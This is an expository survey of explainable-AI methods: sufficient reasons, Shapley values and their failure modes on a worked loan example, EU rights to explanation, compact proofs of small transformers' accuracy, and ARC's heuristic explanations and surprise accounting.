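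The short version guarantees the refusal only when combined with what the officer already believes, and it is misleading if the officer is wrong about the guarantor. Checking it therefore requires knowing the recipient's beliefs as well as the model, which is difficult for a bank that sends everyone the same letter.

Unlike the officer, Ana knows her own details but not the model, so she learns little from hearing that she has no steady job. Halpern and Pearl's general version covers people like her because it lets an explanation include information about how the causes work.

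### Giving each input a score

Importance scores don't select a set of features. They give every feature a number instead. The best-known tool, SHAP, uses Shapley values, which average each input's effect over all orders of revealing the inputs. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) gives the resulting equation:

prediction = average prediction + sum of the scores.

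To compute Ana's scores, let approval be 1 and refusal 0, and again let each feature be "yes" or "no" with probability 1/2, independently of the others. The average prediction is then the probability of approval, 5/16. To score her income, we compare the probability of approval before and after we reveal it, for each set of values that we might already have revealed.

| Already revealed | Approval before | Approval after | Change | Weight |
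|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5/16 | 3/8 | +1/16 | 1/4 |
| No guarantor | 1/8 | 1/4 | +1/8 | 1/12 |
| No steady job | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/12 |
| No default | 5/8 | 3/4 | +1/8 | 1/12 |
| No guarantor, no steady job | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/12 |
| No guarantor, no default | 1/4 | 1/2 | +1/4 | 1/12 |
| No steady job, no default | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/12 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |

The weight is the share of the 24 possible orders in which exactly those values come before income. Multiplying each change by its weight and adding up gives 11/192. The same calculation for the other features gives:

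| Ana's value | Shapley value | In her sufficient reason? |
|---|---|---|
| Income | +11/192 (about +0.06) | No |
| No default | +35/192 (about +0.18) | No |
| No guarantor | −61/192 (about −0.32) | Yes |
| No steady job | −45/192 (about −0.23) | Yes |

The scores add up to −60/192, or −5/16, which is the difference between the average prediction and Ana's refusal.

Income and the clean record get nonzero scores even though they belong to no sufficient reason. Income gets one because it raises the chance of approval when we don't yet know that Ana has no steady job. According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), the interventional version of Shapley values guarantees a score of zero only to a feature that never changes the prediction. Income can change it for someone with a steady job and no guarantor.

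### Whether the scores mislead

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) argues that Shapley values can mislead people about which features matter. The paper defines a feature as relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient reason, and shows that irrelevant features can score higher than relevant ones.

Ana's scores are a mild case, because her two relevant features still have the largest absolute scores. The revised article, *Explainability is Not a Game* (2024), has a more serious example. A college's model predicts how many extracurricular activities a student does. It predicts one for every honours student. For other students, it predicts seven for arts students from urban homes, four for arts students from elsewhere, and none for everyone else. For an honours student from an urban home who studies science, honours status alone guarantees the prediction of one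 activity, yet its Shapley value is 0. The urban home gets about +0.08 and the subject −0.5.

We get zero because the changes from revealing honours status cancel when averaged over all the orders. For example, revealing it first lowers the expected number from 17/12 to 1, but revealing it after the student's subject and home raises the expected number from 1/2 to 1. Létoffé and colleagues report similar failures for models with continuous inputs and outputs.

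One reply is that the scores were never supposed to measure relevance. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that even the interventional and observational versions of Shapley values measure different things. Neither is designed to find feature values that guarantee the prediction. On this view, the zero for honours status is a correct average of its effects.

The reply is mathematically correct, but it doesn't help users who read a score of zero as "this did not matter". Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, compare explanation methods to statistics such as averages and p-values, which summarise a complicated object and are useful only if people know what question they answer. They think importance scores don't meet this condition, because methods that are all meant to find the important features give very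 different results. Ana's Shapley values can help someone who wants to know why her prediction is below average, but someone who wants to know what settled her case needs the sufficient reason.

Létoffé and colleagues propose a corrected score that keeps Shapley's formula but gives a set of features the value 1 if it guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. Ana's missing guarantor and missing job then get 1/2 each, and her other two values get 0. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) notes that deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard even for very simple kinds of classifier, so a score like this one, which is zero for exactly the irrelevant features, is unlikely to be quick to compute in general.

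The corrected tool, nuSHAP, avoids this computation by checking guarantees only over a sample. Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP's five top-ranked features with SHAP's, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (the same ranking). The average was 0.00 for a network that reads handwritten digits and 0.84 for decision trees that classify irises. They conclude that the two tools are essentially uncorrelated. This is true for the digits but too strong for the irises, although some overlap is unavoidable there because the iris data have only four features.

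### Scores that change with the comparison group

Shapley values also depend on which people the tool compares the applicant with. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) gives an example in which the model's output is x₁ − x₂² and a person has x₂ = 4. If the features are independent, the score for x₂ is the population average of x₂² minus 16. If x₂ is spread evenly between 2 and 5, the average is 13 and the score is −3, but if it is spread evenly between 2 and 8, the average is 28 and the score is +12. In both cases, a small increase in x₂ would lower this person's output, so they can't use the sign of the score to decide whether to raise or lower x₂.

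In practice, SHAP estimates these averages from a sample of background data. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) warns that runs with different background data can give different explanations for the same prediction. A recipient should ask for the background data as well as the scores.

Retraining can change the ranking too. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a Lean-checked proof that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose income and savings carry almost the same information, and one model relies more on income while an equally accurate one relies more on savings. Rankings that are faithful to each model must differ, so a single ranking for both must either be wrong about one of them or leave the two features unranked.

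### Replacing the model with a simpler one

A stand-in model imitates the original but is simple enough to read. For the loan model, we could use "approve anyone with a guarantor and no default". This agrees with the original for 15 of the 16 possible applicants. The exception is an applicant with an income, a steady job, no default and no guarantor, which would describe Ana if she found a steady job. Anyone who used the stand-in to advise her would say that a steady job could not help, although the original model would approve her if she had one.

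High average agreement between a stand-in model and the original is therefore weak evidence that the stand-in is right about a particular person. A better test is to compare the two models on that person's details and on the changes the person is considering, which takes only a few runs of the original.

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, studies how accurate a stand-in can be. Rao measures complexity as Dowek's threshold does, by the length K of the shortest program, and defines the smallest possible error of a stand-in with complexity at most k as

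ε_f(k) = the infimum of error(f, g) over all g with K(g) ≤ k.

Any stand-in that is significantly simpler than the original must differ from it on at least one input. If the two agreed everywhere, the stand-in's short program would also compute the original, so the original would be just as simple. For a model that outputs separate classes, the worst-case error is therefore at least the smallest distance between two classes.

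This result follows almost immediately from the definitions, and it shows only that at least one disagreement exists, not how many there are or whether they affect anyone. The complexity is that of the function, not the file that stores it. If a network with millions of weights computes a short rule, that rule is an exact substitute for the network, although we may have no practical way to find it.

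Rao also gives an upper bound for models whose output changes gradually. We can divide the space of inputs into small cubes and store one output for each cube. Suppose the inputs and the output run from 0 to 1, the output changes no faster than the distance between inputs, and we accept an error of 0.1. This method then needs 10,000 cubes for four inputs and more than 10²⁷ for twenty. Many functions have much shorter descriptions, but this growth shows why a table of typical cases becomes impractical as the number of inputs increases.

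### What scores reveal about changing an input

Applicants often want to know whether a change would help them. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that applicants can't reliably learn this from a large class of scores. The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, as Ana's do. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function.

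The theorem makes two further assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around the person's value, and some of the comparison data lie outside that range. Bilodeau and colleagues say that a similar proof works for discrete features with more than a few values, so the theorem does not cover Ana's yes-or-no features.
- The model could be any member of a rich class, which must include functions made of a few linear pieces away from the person's value. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

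Suppose a user has to decide from the score whether the output rises or falls as the feature increases. Let the specificity be the chance of a correct answer in the worst case among models where it rises, and the sensitivity the same for models where it falls. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Tossing a coin achieves 1/2 for both, so the score gives no advantage in the worst case.

We can see why from a model with one input. Suppose the person's value is 0 and the comparison data are spread evenly from −1 to 1. The functions f(t) = t and f(t) = −t both output 0 for this person and both average 0, so any complete method gives both a score of 0, even though the first function rises and the second falls. In general, we can change a function far from the person's value to get any score we like, without changing how it behaves near that value.

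A worst case could be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on eight standard datasets, training ten networks on each. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing at predicting which direction of change would raise the output and at finding features the output was insensitive to. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the input did better on some tabular datasets, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

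Bilodeau and colleagues discuss a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' measured survival. The theorem shows that this does not follow in general. They propose running the model repeatedly with the feature changed. For Ana, one run with a steady job filled in would show whether a job would help.

### When an explanation rules anything out

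Günther and colleagues ask a more basic question, whether an explanation adds any information to the prediction. They start with all the models the recipient considers possible. The prediction rules out some of these, and the explanation may rule out more. They then draw a random finite set of other inputs and look at which patterns of predictions the remaining models could produce on those inputs. An explanation is informative if, with positive probability, it rules out a pattern that the prediction alone allowed.

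SHAP scores are not informative in this sense for decision trees of unlimited depth. A deep tree can put a tiny leaf around each of the other inputs and give that leaf any prediction without changing the scores for the original input. Collecting any finite number of additional explanations does not help. If the recipient knows a limit on the tree's depth, the scores become informative, because a shallow tree has too few leaves to do this.

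Rules with exceptions fail for deep trees for the same reason, but a rule without exceptions is informative at any depth because it determines the prediction for every input that matches it. Similarly, a counterfactual explanation gives an input with a different prediction, which in a complex model reveals nothing about the inputs around it. If that input is the nearest one with a different prediction, however, the explanation is informative because every input closer to the original must have the original prediction.

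Günther and colleagues conjecture that a model can have useful local explanations for all inputs only if it is already simple. Their theorems support this for SHAP scores and rules with exceptions, but rules without exceptions and nearest counterfactuals are informative for complex models too. Both are hard to compute. Practical tools search for a nearby counterfactual without proving that it is the nearest, and rules without exceptions need solvers that scale poorly to large networks.

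The theorems also assume tabular data with continuous inputs. A sufficient reason that fixes an income at exactly €31,250 would then match applicants with probability zero, so it would have to cover a range of incomes to count as a rule without exceptions. The definition of "informative" also requires certainty. A rule with 95 percent precision excludes no pattern on a finite set of inputs, but it is still likely to hold for a randomly chosen applicant who matches it. Günther and colleagues leave such conclusions to future research, so their result is less damaging to probabilistic reasons than it first appears.

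One suggestion is that lenders and others send extra information with an explanation, such as how complex the model is. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* proposes a standard card for this, which would let a doctor reading SHAP scores see which intuitive readings of them are justified for the model in question.

### What an applicant is owed

European law gives people some rights to an explanation, but neither of the two main provisions uses a formal definition. The first, in the General Data Protection Regulation, entitles people subject to automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU Court of Justice interpreted this phrase on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a case in which a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check.

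The court ruled that the customer could demand a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula, or a description of every step, would not be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to say how far different personal data would have led to a different result. If a company claims the information is a trade secret, it must submit the information to the authority or court, which then weighs both sides' interests.

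A contrastive reason comes closest to the court's suggestion. It would tell Ana that either a guarantor or a steady job would have changed the result, with everything else unchanged. For a numerical feature such as income, she would also need the amount, which a contrastive reason leaves out. Her Shapley value of −45/192 for the missing job would not meet the suggestion, because it doesn't show that a job would have changed the result. The word "actually" probably also counts against a stand-in model that uses a different rule from the lender's.

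The second right is in Article 86 of the EU AI Act. It applies when an organisation makes a decision that significantly affects a person, based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including most systems that assess creditworthiness. The person can ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

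A sufficient reason comes closest to giving the "main elements", since it lists only the values that determined the model's output. The system's role is a causal question about the whole procedure, including any staff involved, so Halpern and Pearl's definition fits it better. If a loan officer would have refused Ana regardless of the model's output, a perfect account of the model would not explain the bank's decision.

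Under the timetable adopted in 2024, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. In November 2025, however, the European Commission proposed delaying the main rules for high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for credit scoring. The proposal covered the rules that decide which systems count as high-risk, but not Article 86 itself. If the rules were delayed, a lender could argue that its system is not yet high-risk, so it is uncertain whether Ana could enforce the right in December 2026.

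## Proving a lower bound on a network's accuracy

The proof behind Ana's sufficient reason covers every applicant who shares two of her values, but no others. Someone deciding whether to rely on a network needs to know how often it is right over all its inputs. A test estimates this from a sample, but a proof can establish a lower bound, a value that the network's true accuracy cannot fall below.

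*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposes using proofs of lower bounds on accuracy to measure how well people understand a network. Two kinds of proof require no understanding. The first is to run the network on every possible input and count the right answers, which gives the exact accuracy but can take impossibly long. The second is to note that accuracy is never below zero, which is a short proof of a useless bound. Someone who knows how the network works should be able to find a proof much shorter than the first, with a bound much higher than zero.

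Each proof consists of a program that calculates a number from the network's weights and a mathematical argument that, for any network of the same design, this number is no higher than the true accuracy. A mistaken idea about how the network works can therefore make the bound low, but not false. A reader can check the argument once and then rerun the program, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. They treat the weights as exact real numbers and leave computer rounding errors to future work.

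### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues tested the idea on networks that receive a sequence of four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible sequences, few enough to run them all and compare each bound with the true accuracy. They trained 151 networks from different random starting points, each on 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5 percent of the total. On average, the networks answer 99.92 percent of all sequences correctly.

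The networks are very small transformers, the design used in large language models. A transformer's attention step gives each position in the input a weight and passes on a weighted average of the information at those positions. These networks consist of a single attention step and a direct connection from input to output, which has little effect.

The networks find the largest number by attending more to larger numbers and copying what they attend to. Each increase of 1 in a number's value multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. In the sequence 12, 40, 39, 7, the 40 gets about 77 percent of the attention and the 39 gets nearly all the rest. Each number then raises its own score as a possible output in proportion to the attention it gets, so 40 scores highest. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but the largest number is that small in only one sequence in 7,000. The order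 of the numbers hardly matters. When Gross and colleagues removed the part of the attention calculation that depends on position, accuracy stayed essentially the same.

### Three proofs of different lengths

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 versions of the proof, which fall into three groups. The table gives the average bound over the 151 networks, using the best-performing sub-cubic version.

| Proof | What it uses | Operations | Proved accuracy |
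|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing about how the network works | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 0.9992 |
| Cubic | Attention and the direct connection add up separately, and order hardly matters | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 0.953 |
| Sub-cubic | Also, attention depends on a number's size and hardly at all on the last number in the sequence | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 0.702 |

The cubic proof replaces the 16.8 million sequences with a much smaller set of simple ones. Each contains the largest number, the last number and at most one other value. The last number is included because the network produces its answer at that position. To show that the network is right about 12, 40, 25, 7, for example, it is enough to check simple sequences such as 12, 40, 12, 7 and 25, 40, 25, 7.

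This works because each number in the sequence adds its own term to the lead of the right answer, 40, over any rival. (The total attention also varies, but this only rescales the lead, so it cannot change which answer wins.) If the terms for 12 and 25 together made 40 lose, then two copies of whichever number hurts 40 more would also make it lose. So if 40 wins with two 12s and with two 25s, it also wins with one of each.

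A simple sequence involves at most three different values, so there are no more than 64³ = 262,144 combinations to consider. The proof also assumes the worst order instead of checking every one, which lowers the bound only slightly because position has so little effect. Together these steps reduce the number of operations by a factor of about four million.

The bound falls to 0.953 because the proof counts a sequence as correct only if all the simple sequences it depends on pass, even in the worst order. This leaves 4.7 percent of sequences unproven, although the networks get only about 0.08 percent wrong.

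The sub-cubic proof avoids going through all 64³ combinations by using the fact that numbers well below the largest get little attention, whatever the last number is. It groups these numbers together and assumes the most harmful effect any of them could have when the network copies it. The program then only has to go through pairs of numbers.

This fails when another number in the sequence is close to the largest, because that number also gets a lot of attention. The proof counts such sequences as wrong. About 6 percent of sequences contain a number one below the largest, and about 12 percent contain a number one or two below it.

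### What assuming the worst costs

A proof has to assume that any part of the network it doesn't calculate exactly lowers accuracy as much as possible. If it makes this assumption for two parts separately, it may combine worst-case values that never occur together.

Suppose two parts of a network contribute to the right answer's lead, and both depend on which number is largest. If the largest number is 40, the first part contributes 0 and the second between 9 and 11. If it is 50, the first contributes 10 and the second between −1 and 1. The lead is always at least 9. But the first part's minimum is 0 and the second's is −1, so a proof that takes each minimum separately can only show that the lead is at least −1.

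The remedy is to move the second part's average for each largest number, here 10 or 0, into the first part. The first part is then 10 in both cases and the rest of the second part is at least −1, which gives the correct minimum of 9. Gross and colleagues use this trick in the sub-cubic proof. Without it, the average bound drops from 0.702 to 0.349 for about the same number of operations.

The bounds also depend on how accurate the understanding of the network is. The full table of attention scores has an entry for every pair of last number and attended number. Some sub-cubic proofs replace it with essentially one score per attended number, and these proofs gave tighter bounds for networks whose attention came closer to depending only on the attended number's size. Gross and colleagues found no comparable shortcut for the copying step and had to calculate its full table. They attribute this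 partly to not understanding how a network with only 32 internal values per position copies 64 different numbers.

Length and tightness don't combine into a single score. The proofs that used more understanding of the network were shorter, but their bounds were usually looser because each simplification ignored some detail. An explanation is better than another by both measures if its proof is shorter and tighter, but the measures don't determine whether a short, loose proof is better than a long, tight one.

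The cubic proof's advantage over brute force grows quickly with input length. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, running every sequence would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, which no computer could perform. The cubic proof takes less than two minutes and establishes that average accuracy is at least 0.884.

These figures apply when every sequence is equally likely. The proofs bound the accuracy separately for different groups of sequences, so a user who expects a different mix can reweight the groups. A test score can be reweighted this way only if the test contained enough examples from each group.

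### Small errors that compound

Gross and colleagues found that the main obstacle is the accumulation of small errors with no known pattern. The table of attention scores is a product of several weight matrices. Simplifying the finished table causes only a small error. But when they simplified each matrix first and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, their limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the resulting bound on accuracy was trivial.

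Errors without a pattern usually cancel to a large extent. If 1,024 errors of size 0.01 have random signs, their sum is typically about 0.3, but it could be as large as 10.24. To exclude the worst case, a proof needs a reason why the errors can't all have the same sign. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason.

Additional layers make the problem worse, because each one can magnify the errors it receives. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives the rule for a network that an explanation describes layer by layer:

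error after layer l ≤ Kₗ × (error after layer l − 1) + new error in layer l,

where Kₗ is the most by which layer l can magnify a difference between two inputs. If every layer adds an error of 0.01 and can triple the errors it receives, the limit after ten layers is about 295. The actual error may still be tiny. Gross and colleagues suggest that one way forward may be to replace the worst case with an estimate of the typical case, as heuristic arguments do.

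### Group operations and modular addition

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used proofs to test rival explanations of the same kind of network. In their main example, a network receives two of the 120 possible rearrangements of five objects and must output the rearrangement that has the same effect as doing both in turn. Two earlier teams had studied such networks and described different algorithms.

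Wu and colleagues found structure that both teams had missed and used it to build an idealised version of each network. This version is so symmetrical that running it on one input shows how far the right answer leads on every input. They then calculated a limit on how much the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. The real network must be right on any input where the lead is larger than this limit.

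Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks and proved an accuracy of at least 95 percent for 45 of them. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds to run all 14,400 pairs. For about half the networks, the bound was zero. These failed proofs revealed a gap in the researchers' understanding. When they inspected the networks, they found that many departed from the idealised version, for example because some of the expected units were missing.

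A proof based on one of the earlier explanations gave a bound of zero for every network. Experiments that altered parts of the network had seemed consistent with that explanation, but Wu and colleagues got similar results from a network for which the explanation could not be true. They don't regard the zero as a refutation, since they may have made overly pessimistic assumptions when turning the explanation into a proof. So although a high bound is good evidence for an explanation, a low one is only weak evidence against it.

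*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) compares four methods of explaining networks and finds compact proofs promising because they take both accuracy and simplicity into account. Jaburi also worked on the group networks, so this assessment is not independent. Even a tight bound does not rule out a different mechanism that fits the network equally well.

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies transformers that add two numbers and keep the remainder on division by 59, so that 40 and 30 give 11. Unlike the networks that find the largest number, these have a layer of 512 ReLU units after the attention step. Earlier researchers had described this layer's inputs and outputs, but had checked the description only by running the network on every input.

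Yip and colleagues found that the units together approximate an integral. For inputs a and b and a possible answer c, the integral from −π to π is

∫ ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) × cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)),

where ReLU replaces negative values with 0 and k is a multiple of 2π/59. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct remainder. Each unit supplies one thin rectangle of the area under the curve, and the network adds the rectangles up.

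The widths and positions of the rectangles are enough to prove a limit on the approximation's error for all inputs. For the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the proved limits were between 48 and 70 percent of the integral's average size, while the actual errors were 3 to 5 percent. The limits show that the layer roughly computes the integral, but they apply only to this layer and do not bound how often the whole network is right.

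### Guarantees for parts of larger networks

Many researchers look for a circuit, a small part of a network that reproduces the network's behaviour when they hold the rest constant. They usually test the circuit on sample inputs. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) instead prove that the circuit's output stays within a set tolerance of the full network's output throughout a small region around each sample. They place a copy of the circuit beside the full network, feed both the same input, and use a neural-network verifier to bound the difference between their outputs.

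Hadad and colleagues' basic search works like the deletion algorithm for sufficient reasons, except that it removes parts of the network instead of freeing input values. One pass isn't always enough. If two units add equal and opposite amounts to the output, removing either one changes the output, so the search keeps both even though it could safely remove the pair. They prove that one pass is enough under a stricter test, in which the circuit must also keep working when the removed parts take any of the values they could have had across the region. The proof also needs a technical condition on which combinations of values are possible.

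On small networks that read handwritten digits, circuits found by sampling had 12.6 units on average, but only 19 percent of them stayed within the tolerance throughout the region. All the proved circuits did, but they averaged 15.8 units and each took about ten minutes to find, instead of a third of a second. The proofs guarantee that each circuit agrees with the network, including where the network is wrong, so they do not bound the network's accuracy. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) similarly extends findings about a transformer's attention from one input to a bounded region around it.

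For language models, writing each proof by hand would take too long. *Interactions between crosscoder features* outlines how to generate one automatically from a crosscoder, a second network that describes the activity in many layers of a model using a single list of features. The experiments used a 33-million-weight model that writes simple stories. The error bounds were small enough to be informative within a single layer of ReLU-type units, but too large across the whole model to prove anything useful about its performance.

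Researchers often interpret language models through simpler stand-ins for individual layers. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) study such stand-ins for GPT-2, a language model from 2019. They prove an upper limit on how far each stand-in can differ from what it is supposed to reproduce when someone replaces words in a sentence with synonyms. This limit grows in later layers, and they doubt that the stand-ins there still support meaningful interpretations. Retraining one stand-in reduced its limit by about 90 percent, but they could still guarantee only that two or three of its 20 most active features would stay in the top 20 after such a change.

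Ladner and Althoff also report bounds for stand-ins in larger models, including Llama 3.2 1B, which has about a billion weights. But they analyse each layer separately and cannot yet combine the results into a proof about a whole model.

The largest networks so far with a useful proved bound on accuracy over all inputs are the transformers that find the largest number and Wu and colleagues' group networks, all of which have only one layer. A transformer for four numbers has about 8,300 weights, while DeepSeek-V3 has tens of millions of times as many. A proof of accuracy also needs an exact definition of the right answer, which exists for finding the largest number but not for most questions that people ask a language model.

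## Explaining a network's behaviour without a full proof

Anyone proving a network's accuracy has to assume the worst case for every quantity they don't calculate. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research organisation, has been working since 2022 on explanations that can be used to estimate these quantities instead. It defines an explanation as a formal object that an algorithm takes as input to produce an estimate. The estimate isn't guaranteed to be correct, and the explanation doesn't have to be human-readable.

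The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) argues that proof is too strict a standard for large networks, because it is hard to prove that structure is absent. Suppose one unit in an image classifier detects curves and passes its result to a later unit. To prove that the later unit responds to curves, we would have to show that no other unit cancels the first one's signal. Researchers normally assume no such unit exists until someone finds one, and the Center wants to make this kind of assumption precise.

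### Presuming independence

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, start from a rule that mathematicians already use informally. If we have estimates for the probabilities of A and B but know nothing about how the two are related, we estimate

P(A and B) ≈ P(A) × P(B),

and revise the estimate if someone points out a connection. An argument that uses this rule is a heuristic argument.

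One of their examples is twin primes, pairs such as 11 and 13 that differ by 2. Near a large number x, about one number in ln x is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. If we treat "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent, both hold with probability 1/(ln x)². Adding up these probabilities for every x up to one million gives an estimate of about 6,247 pairs.

We can then correct the estimate for connections we notice. If x is an odd prime, x + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime and raises the estimate to 12,494. A prime x other than 3 is not a multiple of 3, so x + 2 is a multiple of 3 half the time instead of a third. This lowers the estimate by a quarter, to 9,370. The same correction for 5 gives 8,785, and the corrections for all larger primes bring it to 8,248. The actual number of pairs is 8,169.

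The same rule fails completely for pairs x and x + 1. Its initial estimate is also 6,247, but one of two neighbouring numbers is always even, so the only pair of primes is 2 and 3. Christiano and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. The probabilities in a heuristic argument account for chance, such as a stretch of numbers with unusually few primes, but not for connections that nobody has noticed yet. Until someone notices that every pair contains an even number, the argument gives probability 1 to the false claim that infinitely many such pairs of primes exist.

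### From arguments to estimates

A heuristic estimator is a program that takes a mathematical expression and a set of arguments about it, and returns a best estimate of the expression's value. It always returns a number, unlike a proof checker, which gives no verdict until it receives a valid proof.

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101 through √120. With no information about the digits, the estimate for each is 4.5, so the estimate for the sum is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the digit for √101 is 5 raises the estimate for the sum to 90.5. Proofs for all twenty digits bring it to 78, the exact sum.

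The first proof was correct, but it moved the estimate further from 78. The 2022 paper says to expect this from any estimator. It also says that someone who picks arguments to mislead will usually succeed, for instance by submitting proofs only for the high digits. A heuristic estimate is therefore only as good as the search for arguments behind it, and someone who sees only the estimate can't judge that search.

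Nobody has yet written a satisfactory general estimator. The 2022 paper lists six conditions for one, including that it respects proofs, ignores irrelevant arguments and estimates a sum by adding its estimates of the parts, and says that no known estimator meets all six. The 2024 paper adds that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. For example, before it receives the proof about √101, its prediction of the estimate it will give afterwards should still be 90. One formal version requires errors to average out over a known range of problems, and the paper shows that even this can be computationally intractable.

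Estimates are easier to produce for particular networks. For the transformers that find the largest of several numbers, ARC produced a heuristic explanation that roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the error terms instead of bounding them. The explanation's estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds.

### Counting the surprise that remains

ARC also needs a way to compare explanations. Its method, surprise accounting, measures how surprising a behaviour still is once we have the explanation, and adds the cost of the explanation itself:

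total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation.

Both are measured in bits, where one bit is the surprise of correctly calling a fair coin toss. An explanation adds bits whenever it relies on something that could have been different and happened to fit.

The Alignment Research Center analyses a circuit with eight true-or-false inputs. The circuit has two halves, which both take all eight inputs. Each half is a tree of seven AND and OR gates, with NOT gates on some of the wires, and a final gate combines the two results. The circuit looks random, but it outputs "true" for all 256 possible combinations of inputs.

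| Explanation | Bits to state it | Bits of surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each output is equally likely to be true or false, so 256 "true" outputs carry 256 bits of surprise. An OR gate outputs "true" for three quarters of random inputs. Specifying that the final gate is an OR rather than an AND takes one bit and reduces the surprise to 256 × log₂(4/3) ≈ 106.25 bits.

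The next explanation compares the halves wire by wire. In each of the eight pairs of input wires, exactly one wire has a NOT gate. In each of the other seven pairs, either both wires have one or neither does. Stating these 15 facts takes 15 bits. They imply that the two halves tend to disagree, which raises the estimated chance of a "true" output from 0.75 to 0.78125. The saving is 15.08 bits, only 0.08 more than the facts take to state.

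It becomes valuable once we notice that wherever one half has an AND gate, the other has an OR gate. This takes another seven bits. One half is then the negation of the other, because "not (a and b)" means the same as "(not a) or (not b)". A statement or its negation is always true, so no surprise remains. This explanation is a proof, unlike the two before it.

We can be fairly sure that 23 bits is the minimum, because one half of the example was chosen at random and the other half is its negation. In general, ARC suggests comparing the total with the amount of selection that produced the behaviour. If they match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

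Surprise accounting solves a problem with the compact proofs, whose length and tightness have no common unit. Like Dowek's Kolmogorov threshold, it favours short descriptions, but it also counts whatever a description leaves unexplained. A network that has memorised unrelated facts may have no better explanation than a table of those facts, and then the table is good enough. However, the totals depend on what we count as an alternative. Specifying "OR and not AND" adds one bit only if those were the only two options and both were equally likely, and the options for a language model's weights are much less clear.

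### The no-coincidence conjecture

All this assumes that surprising behaviour has a reason someone could state. The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed that when an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turns this into a formal conjecture about reversible circuits, in which every gate can run backwards, so different inputs always give different outputs.

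Let C be a reversible circuit that takes 3n bits and outputs 3n bits. Let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. The computational no-coincidence conjecture holds that there is a verifier V, running in polynomial time, that reads a circuit C and a string π such that:

- for every C with property P, some π of length polynomial in the size of C makes V accept;
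- for 99 percent of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

For n = 10, there are 2²⁰ inputs that end in ten zeros. If the outputs behaved like random strings, each would end in ten zeros with probability 1/1,024, so we would expect about 1,024 such outputs. The probability of getting none would be about e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or less than 1 in 10⁴⁴⁴. Some circuits do have the property, but for a clear reason. For instance, a circuit that flips every bit turns ten final zeros into ten final ones.

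The verifier is weaker than a proof checker, because it may accept some circuits that lack the property. If the conjecture required 100 percent instead of 99, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most computer scientists believe is false. ARC also had to replace an earlier property, that the circuit always outputs 1, because a verifier could test for it on a few random inputs without any explanation.

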